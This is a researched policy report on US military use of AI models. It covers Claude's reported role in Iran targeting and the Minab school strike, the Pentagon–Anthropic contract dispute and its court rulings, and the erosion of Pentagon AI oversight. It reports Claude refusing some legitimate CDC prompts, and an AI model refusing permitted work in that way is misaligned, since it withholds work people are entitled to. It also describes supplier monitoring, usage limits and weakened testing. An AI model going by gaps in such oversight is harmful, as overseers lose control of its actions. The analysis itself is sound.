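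The role of Anthropic's Claude is less clear. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Kane and Chaudhry go further, saying that Claude generated the first day's targets. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, and does not directly create targets. Press reports also linked Claude to the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, through an unspecified Palantir system.

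On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has named at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming them, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

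Most accounts agree that the target record was years out of date. The school had once been part of the base, and a fence had since separated the two. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noted changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the note. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays that, according to CNN's sources, a separate surveillance tool had also picked up the changes, but its findings never reached the targeting database.

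Whether AI contributed is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said much the same. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review had reached a different conclusion. They blamed old intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the administration. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) had already reported that the cuts included the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm.

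Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October. That month, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

It could be that people failed to update a record, software carried the old record onto a target list, and an officer then approved it. A human's final decision would settle who was formally responsible, but it would not show that the person had any way of seeing the school. There is strong public evidence that bad data caused the strike, but it does not yet show how much difference AI made.

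### The case that AI can spare civilians

Human judgement has also led to civilian deaths. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. They might not have fired if they had trusted the system more.

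The Minab strike can also support this side of the argument. If CNN's sources are right, a surveillance tool had detected information that was missing from the targeting database, and the failure was that nobody had connected the two. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

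The invented headquarters shows why using AI as a checker could work. Suppose a second tool compares all 1,000 recommendations with recent imagery and flags 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 correct ones. If the officer spends the same 5.6 hours on only those 170 cases, each gets almost two minutes, about six times as long as before. Even if the officer catches every flagged error, the 20 that the tool missed would pass without review, so the headquarters would still need to spot-check the unflagged recommendations.

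Better data handling may also leave people more time to think. Drew Cukor, who first led the Maven project, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

These figures measure speed and staffing, and are weak evidence about civilian deaths. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but gives no error rates. The public accuracy figures are low, though old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer software may do much better, and an analyst working with Maven may do better than either alone.

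Neither the American nor the Israeli military appears to have published a comparison of civilian deaths in similar strikes with and without AI. RUSI accepts that AI could make targeting more precise, but judges that Israel used it in Gaza more for speed than accuracy. Commanders can use the time AI saves to check the same number of targets more carefully or to attack more targets, and American forces struck ten times as many on the first day in Iran.

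## Contract limits on how militaries may use AI models

Governments write most of their own safety requirements, but a company that supplies an AI model can add others. In 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove suppliers' limits from its contracts. Two federal courts heard its dispute with Anthropic and reached opposite results. The court records describe in unusual detail what a supplier can still control once its model runs on a military network.

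### Three places to set a limit

A supplier can limit a model through its training, software that monitors or blocks requests, and a usage policy that customers agree to follow. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described all three in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The table compares the commercial version of Claude with Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms since March 2025.

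| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow certain values and refuse some tasks | Training still shapes what the model will do, but Anthropic tailors the model to government work |
| Monitoring | Software looks for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Software gives prompts a risk score, but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
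| Usage policy | Customers agree not to use the model for listed purposes | The list is shorter, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it |

Training is the only one of these limits that can stop a request on a classified network, because it is part of the model that Anthropic hands over. It is also the least precise. An analyst might give a model a table of phone locations and ask which phone spent every night at one address. The table may not show whether the phone belongs to a foreign spy or an ordinary American, or whether this is the analyst's first such request or one of a million. Training the model to refuse such requests would obstruct lawful intelligence work, but if it were trained to help, it would also help with mass surveillance.

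A usage policy can state that distinction, but compliance depends on the customer's good faith. Judge Lin found that the policy for Pentagon work was a purely contractual limit and that Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts. If Pentagon staff broke the policy, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a leak or a partner company.

Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a copy of Claude after delivering it. To change the model's behaviour, the company must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it for operations. A supplier therefore has influence mostly when it provides a new version.

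### How the dispute unfolded

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the policy for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of what Claude might do in war, in which the model identifies a target, determines that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike.

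In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, exchanged draft wording by email from December until early March.

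On 9 January, while negotiations were still under way, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. His AI strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, according to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was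 essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He made formal determinations under two laws on 3 March, and the company received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

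Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 9 March the company sued in San Francisco over one designation and asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the other. It needed two cases because only the D.C. Circuit can review decisions made under the law behind the second designation.

In early rulings, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in her case on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

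### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that the military should answer to a president, whom voters can remove, rather than to the head of a software company, and that a military that depends on a model in combat cannot ask its maker for permission. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A commander facing incoming missiles may have no time for that call. Adding suppliers would make the problem worse, because a headquarters using five companies' models might have to follow five different lists of forbidden uses.

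Michael also worried about an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court linked the episode to the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

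The America First Policy Institute, a think tank whose senior fellow filed a brief for the government, makes the same case in more general terms. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a tool that a mission depends on.

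Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows where its own model fails. In January, Amodei wrote to Michael that the company had based its proposed limits on its understanding of "how these particular models behave", and did not mean to second-guess military expertise. Anthropic thought that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

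An "any lawful use" clause permits a great deal in both autonomous weapons and surveillance. No federal statute requires a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Agencies may also buy location data that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. A supplier that accepts the clause therefore accepts whatever the law allows now and whatever a later change might allow.

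The Pentagon's own statements suggest that the limits would have ruled out little it wanted to do. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the Pentagon had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. If that was its full position, the dispute was mainly over whether a supplier should be able to hold the government to it.

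Anthropic's limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance rest on different arguments. The argument against autonomous warfare is about reliability, so it should weaken as models improve, and the Pentagon could test it independently. The surveillance argument gets stronger as models improve, because a more capable model can extract more from data that agencies already hold lawfully. Whether Congress or a company should deal with that problem is a political question. Anthropic has no special expertise in answering it, though it may have noticed the problem early.

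The Pentagon's fear of a sudden shutdown is less well supported than its claim to authority, because Anthropic could not access a model once it was deployed, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The Pentagon could have declined Anthropic's terms and bought elsewhere. Neither court questioned its right to do so, and the lawsuits were about the further penalties.

### Judge Lin's ruling

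The San Francisco case was about section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress enacted out of concern about attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. The section defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions named foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements" as the sources of this risk.

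On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the designation was arbitrary. She also ruled that the government had punished the company for protected speech and denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She decided for the government on one main point, rejecting the claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

The government offered little evidence for its decisions. Its entire rationale came from a four-page memo that Michael approved on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had already announced the decisions. He warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. The government's lawyers later offered no evidence that the company could do this. They argued instead that Anthropic might hide a change in a future model, but conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other model whose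 workings are opaque.

Judge Lin did not think officials had acted as if they believed the remaining claim, that the government could not trust Anthropic. They had threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, had kept negotiating after the designation, and were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive government work.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

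The other designation was based on section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on the security of government technology purchases. The section's definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its function. On 25 September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

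Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition does not require a bad motive. The D.C. Circuit noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The majority saw this as manipulating a product so as to deny its function.

The commercial model had the restrictions that most clearly stopped government work. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Judge Lin thought this incident had little to do with malice or sabotage, but the majority considered malice irrelevant.

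The majority also rejected Anthropic's defence that it has no "kill switch". Bot Mutiny quotes the judges as saying that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one through training. The law allows an exclusion only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude.

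Henderson thought "manipulate" required intentional subversion and deceit, because the same sentence lists sabotage and malicious functions. On her reading, an honest and open contract restriction would not qualify. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat itself.

Her warning is persuasive because the majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI company. All the leading developers release new versions of their models and train them to refuse some requests. At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those descriptions fit Anthropic's competitors equally well. Anthropic differed from them in refusing the contract term, so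 under this ruling a Secretary has wide discretion over which supplier to exclude.

Still, the majority's position has some merit. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and a part that fails at a critical moment endangers troops whether its maker is hostile or merely cautious. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. But Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

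### Why the courts disagreed

| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk? | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, whatever its motive |
| Which technical fact mattered most? | Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model | Anthropic shapes each new model |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
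| Did the company need a hearing first? | Yes | No, a prompt hearing afterwards was enough |

The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts also reviewed different actions, since Judge Lin had to consider Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors as well as a designation.

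The disagreement about free speech is harder to explain, because both courts looked at the same few weeks. Extracts in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) show that the majority relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded with a large contract. It took action only when the company rejected the term. Henderson did not reach this question because she had already found that the law did not authorise the exclusion.

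Judge Lin observed that the two usage limits had been in force for two years without any official calling them a security risk. In her view, the new factor in early 2026 was publicity, and Michael complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. The memo supports Judge Lin's view, since it lists publicity among the reasons the risk had grown. A later filing in her case also supports it. In that filing, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If that was the real fear, signing the contract would not have removed it. The majority has the stronger argument on a narrower point, that the Pentagon would probably not have acted if Anthropic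 had agreed.

### What remains in force

The designation under the 2018 law still stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Judge Lin struck down the other designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring contractors from any business with Anthropic.

Contractors still face uncertainty. In the San Francisco case, government lawyers said the designation under section 3252 would not stop a defence contractor from using Claude for other customers, or as a general tool for writing military software. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, lists these assurances. But they concerned the designation that Judge Lin has since struck down, and contractors cannot assume they apply to the surviving one. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands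 the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the appeals ruling has added to this uncertainty.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. As of 5 December 2026, neither a decision on the request nor a settlement appears to be public.

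### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns or would ever hold a veto. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

In a statement on 28 February, OpenAI named three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also published part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

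That term is much narrower than the red line, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to control each attack. OpenAI said the contract refers to law and policy as they stood when it was signed, so a later, looser directive would not widen what the Pentagon may do. But the directive in force at signing already permits autonomous weapons.

OpenAI's surveillance term is stronger. In early March, after criticism, the company announced additional wording that bars intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government has bought. Agencies can often buy such data lawfully, so the term appears to prohibit something the law allows. But it covers only deliberate surveillance, so it does not bar the unintended collection that worried Anthropic.

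OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and keep security-cleared staff involved. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI can detect misuse that Anthropic could not have seen on Claude Gov. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety software "safety theater", though he was describing a competitor that had just won the business. No public evidence shows how well the software works on classified networks.

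Google's position is known mainly from press reports. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to classified use of its models for any lawful government purpose. The reported text says that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also that Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Axios reported in February that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. xAI does not appear to have published any limits of its own.

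| Supplier | Does its stated limit go beyond existing rules? | Could it detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Yes, on both surveillance and autonomous warfare | Hardly, because it could not see prompts |
| OpenAI | On deliberate surveillance, yes; on weapons, barely | Possibly, through its own software and cleared staff |
| Google | Unclear, because "appropriate" oversight has no fixed meaning | Not publicly known |
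| xAI | No published limit | No published limit to breach |

A supplier that detected a breach would still have to object, sue or withhold the model, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes each of these riskier. A company that restricts its next model because the Pentagon broke a promise would be doing what the majority called manipulation.

### Supplier control under NSPM-11

In June, NSPM-11 extended the Pentagon's position to military and intelligence AI across the government. It requires that no company be able to block or degrade a system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without approval.

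This rule is hardest on the limits that a supplier can enforce. Anthropic's two restrictions might have complied with a literal reading of the rule, because a written usage policy does not physically block anything. Claude Gov would also have met the condition on modification, because the Pentagon tests and approves each new model. Safety software that a supplier runs itself is harder to reconcile with the rule, because it is designed to stop some requests. OpenAI's arrangement may still be acceptable if the government knowingly agreed to it, or if officials decide that refusing a single request does not degrade the whole system.

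The memorandum requires ending contracts only with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. This should protect a supplier that objects once and then gives way, but it gives less protection to one that keeps enforcing a limit in its contract, because each refusal could count as another act against the policy.

The agency head can grant an exception that postpones the termination for up to a year. If an intelligence agency used a model to find flaws in its networks and needed nine months to replace it, an exception would let the agency keep the model during the changeover. The exception would not establish that the supplier had been right to impose the limit.

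Ending a contract is a milder penalty than a supply chain designation because the company can still sell to other customers and is not labeled a threat. But the rule limits officials' ability to bargain. An agency that might once have accepted a narrow restriction to get the best available model now has to consider whether enforcing that restriction would later oblige it to drop the supplier.

A company that objects can still refuse to sell to the military, but refusing costs more once other firms have built its model into their products. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the full set of penalties could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The agreement that started the dispute was worth at most $200 million over two years.

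## How requirements lose force without being repealed

The Pentagon uses "any lawful use" clauses to remove limits written by suppliers, but its own limits can also weaken without any change to their wording. A Secretary can give officials a general power to waive rules, or give a rule's key term a new meaning. The staff who apply a rule can leave, and some rules were never binding. All four have affected American rules on military AI, although the public record shows no use of the waiver power.

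### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation on 9 January 2026, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises for contractors. Of the three, the AI strategy matters most for safety requirements. Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth told the Department of War to eliminate blockers to data sharing, authorisations to operate, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. An authorisation to operate is an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running software on a military network.

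Hegseth's list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing and security authorisation among those policies. But he may instead have meant obstacles that slow testing, such as a shortage of test ranges, which testers would also like removed.

The same passage creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, runs it. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth, in a speech, called the board a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can also take problems to the Deputy Secretary.

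Older waiver powers came with conditions. For example, officials could skip the senior review only for urgent military need, and waivers under the 2024 framework required written reasons and had a one-year limit. The January strategy does not require the board to show that a waiver is needed, limit how long it lasts, record the reasons for it, or tell anyone outside the department.

The table applies the board's power, as written, to some of the main requirements.

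| Requirement | Source | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | On its face, yes |
| Legal review of new weapons | Pentagon directives | On its face, yes, but the law of armed conflict would still apply |
| Testing AI on data its developer has never seen | Pentagon manual | Yes |
| Authorisation to operate | Government and Pentagon policy, backed by a security statute | Only the Pentagon's own steps |
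| Operational testing of a major weapon before full-rate production | Statute | No |
| Reports to Congress on waivers of Directive 3000.09 | Statute | No |

The testing statute covers major acquisition programmes, and a chatbot or target-ranking tool that the Pentagon buys as a software service may never become one. The most important tests for such tools therefore come from documents that the board can waive. The board probably cannot waive a presidential memorandum, because a Secretary can delegate only the powers he holds. This limit protected the 2024 framework for five months, until Trump rescinded it.

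No waiver granted by the board appears to be public. That is only weak evidence that the board has done little, because the strategy doesn't require it to publish decisions and its power to grant waivers can affect testing without being used. Suppose testers want six more weeks of night trials for a targeting tool, but the project's leader wants to field it now. The leader can take the dispute to the board at its next monthly meeting. If the testers expect to lose there, they may settle for two weeks. The prospect of a waiver would then have shortened the trials without the board granting one.

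The board's independence is doubtful because Michael is responsible both for adopting AI quickly and for several of the checks that slow adoption. His office sets the risk and reliability thresholds for autonomous weapons, and he takes part in the senior review of those weapons. Since August 2025 he has also overseen the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI.

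### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, and that the people who impose slow approvals do not bear the consequences. In the strategy he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, but AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. By that definition, he was accepting some misbehaviour in exchange for speed. In a January speech quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), he also complained that the Pentagon runs on committee cycles "measured in months and years".

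If the services take three to six months to authorise software, as Courtney found, a language model may be out of date before anyone can use it. Poor tools also put soldiers at risk, and a rule written for software that changed every few years may do little good when models change every few weeks.

Besides shortening queues, the strategy puts the burden of justification on whoever says no. An office that refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. The CDAO must measure how fast projects deploy, rank them by speed and impact, and report monthly. Hegseth also ordered measures of usage and mission impact, but none of error rates or accidents. As a result, the monthly reports will show the benefit of fielding a tool a month early, but will show the discovery of a dangerous fault mainly as a delay.

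*Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a law paper from George Washington University, argues that the strategy treats oversight and speed as a zero-sum trade-off. It says governance used to be the default, with occasional exceptions, but the board has made it negotiable case by case. It also says "any lawful use" terms move responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. The department now has more discretion, but retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the workforce that buys AI and would need to use that discretion well.

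That last argument is the paper's strongest. A broad waiver power is more dangerous when the experienced staff who can tell a pointless form from a necessary test have left. The paper's concern about the board itself remains a prediction while the board's decisions are secret.

Speeding up deployment doesn't always require waiving a check. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reports that the Army opened a platform in October to speed up security accreditation for software vendors, and plans to use advanced AI models for some of the testing. If this works, the check will stay in place and take less time. But the Army would then depend on the testing model, and a flaw that the model cannot detect could pass in every product it examines.

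### A new meaning for "Responsible AI"

The Pentagon has used the term "Responsible AI" for several years. In a report of 14 October 2026, GAO describes it as an approach to designing, developing, deploying and using AI that puts the department's five ethical principles into practice and makes systems trustworthy. The department's 2022 implementation plan also presented it as a way to speed up adoption, on the grounds that people adopt a system sooner when they trust it.

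In the January strategy, Hegseth "clarified" the term under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", and attached two requirements to it. The Pentagon must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and it must use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Neither requirement concerns testing, monitoring or the ability to switch a system off.

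For example, an agency might be choosing between two models to summarise intercepted messages. The first invents a fact in one summary out of 50, and its supplier accepts every lawful use. The second does so in one out of 500, but its supplier forbids one lawful use that the agency has no plans for. The second model has the better claim to be called responsible under the older meaning, since reliability was one of the five principles, but it fails under the January wording because of its supplier's policy.

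Redefining a requirement is harder to notice than repealing it, because training courses, job titles and policy documents that refer to Responsible AI can all stay the same, and an official can truthfully report that a project complies. Hegseth also told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, so routine edits can spread the new meaning.

It is uncertain how far this has gone. Hegseth did not withdraw the ethical principles, and the latest public text of Directive 3000.09 still requires weapons to be consistent with them. GAO was still using the older definition nine months later. The new requirement on truthfulness might also help. The CDAO had 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", which then become a primary criterion in buying AI. A benchmark that counted invented facts would measure a real safety problem. But the strategy does not define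 objectivity, and the George Washington paper objects that contracting officers received no method for judging it. A benchmark could just as easily score a model on whether the department approves of its answers to political questions.

### Fewer people to apply the rules

A review requirement can lose force when there are too few staff to carry out the reviews. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO study. CDAO officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the other posts or add staff during a restructuring.

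The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by that month, or 126 for each of the division's three members, compared with about 38 each for a full team of ten. The division advises and trains people and leaves most reviews to the armed services and agencies. Still, if each use needed two weeks of one adviser's time, three people would take almost five years to reach them all, and ten would take about a year and a half.

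The main forum for sharing problems, the Responsible AI Working Council set up in 2021, also held no meetings from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department had difficulties they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what others were doing. The council has resumed, but it has no charter defining roles or how often it must meet, and GAO warns that it could lapse again.

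Nobody has cancelled the 2022 implementation plan, but 29 of its 64 lines of work were unfinished as of April 2026. Each reorganisation raises the chance that a task is transferred to a new office without the people who were doing it. The Pentagon closed the CDAO's predecessor in 2022, and in August 2025 it moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, under Michael. By autumn 2026, a notice on Soldier Systems (2026) described a "Super Intelligence Office" that supports the Maven Smart System and aims for an "SI-First" military. This office may be the CDAO under another name.

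The largest documented cut was to operational testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to 46. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. Testing did not stop, because the armed services run most operational tests themselves. But the office approves test plans for major programmes and reports independently on the results to the Secretary and Congress. With about half the staff, it is less likely to notice gaps in a plan, such as daytime-only trials for a weapon meant to work at night.

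Staff cuts can weaken even a requirement set by statute. Congress created the operational test office by law in 1983, and the Barrier Removal Board could not abolish it. But the law requires only enough professional staff to do the job and sets no number, so a Secretary can halve the office without repealing or waiving anything. Congress also wrote the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law in 2022, but the cuts Allam described still reached the civilian-harm programme it belongs to. The programme's staff study past strikes and help commanders avoid repeating mistakes, and they are among the people who might notice an outdated entry for a school.

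### Guidance that nobody has to follow

The ethical principles of 2020 are broad, so in May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense issued a memo with six "foundational tenets" for putting them into practice:

- governance, meaning bodies and procedures for oversight and accountability;
- warfighter trust, through training, testing and real-time monitoring;
- attention to risk throughout the life of an AI product, including its purchase;
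- requirements validation, which means building Responsible AI into the formal list of what a system must do;
- cooperation with industry, universities and allies on shared norms;
- a workforce trained to do all this.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO study, told NPR that the tenets are a memo, not a department instruction. Although they read like instructions, a team that ignores them breaks no rule, so it needs no waiver and leaves no record of doing so.

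GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon, including its five armed services and two of its intelligence agencies, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The table combines the answers reported by NPR and in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Question | Answers from ten officials |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in using the system in operations? | Six yes, four no |
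| Do the system's requirements align with the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor its output after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Has your component set up an oversight body, or begun to? | Nine had |
| Has it set up oversight activities, or begun to? | Seven had |

The four officials in the first row who had found no risks are more worrying than the six who had identified some. Every AI system has some operational risk, so the six were probably doing their job.

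The contents of the requirements list matter most in practice, because the contractor builds to that list and testers check against it. Suppose the list for a target-recognition tool requires 95% accuracy but doesn't require a way for operators to see why the tool selected a target. The contractor has no reason to build that function, and the finished tool can pass every test without it. Adding it later costs far more than including it from the start.

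Three officials did not know whether their systems would be monitored. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the teams may not have decided yet, so these answers do not show that the systems lack monitoring. But a team that has made no plan may not collect the data that monitoring needs.

Findings from ten projects cannot be generalized to the whole department, as GAO cautions. The projects were under 3% of the 378 uses on record, and officials thought the true total was higher. GAO did not choose them at random, and even if it had, four out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 12% to 74% of all projects. The officials were also describing their own work, which gives them a reason to sound careful.

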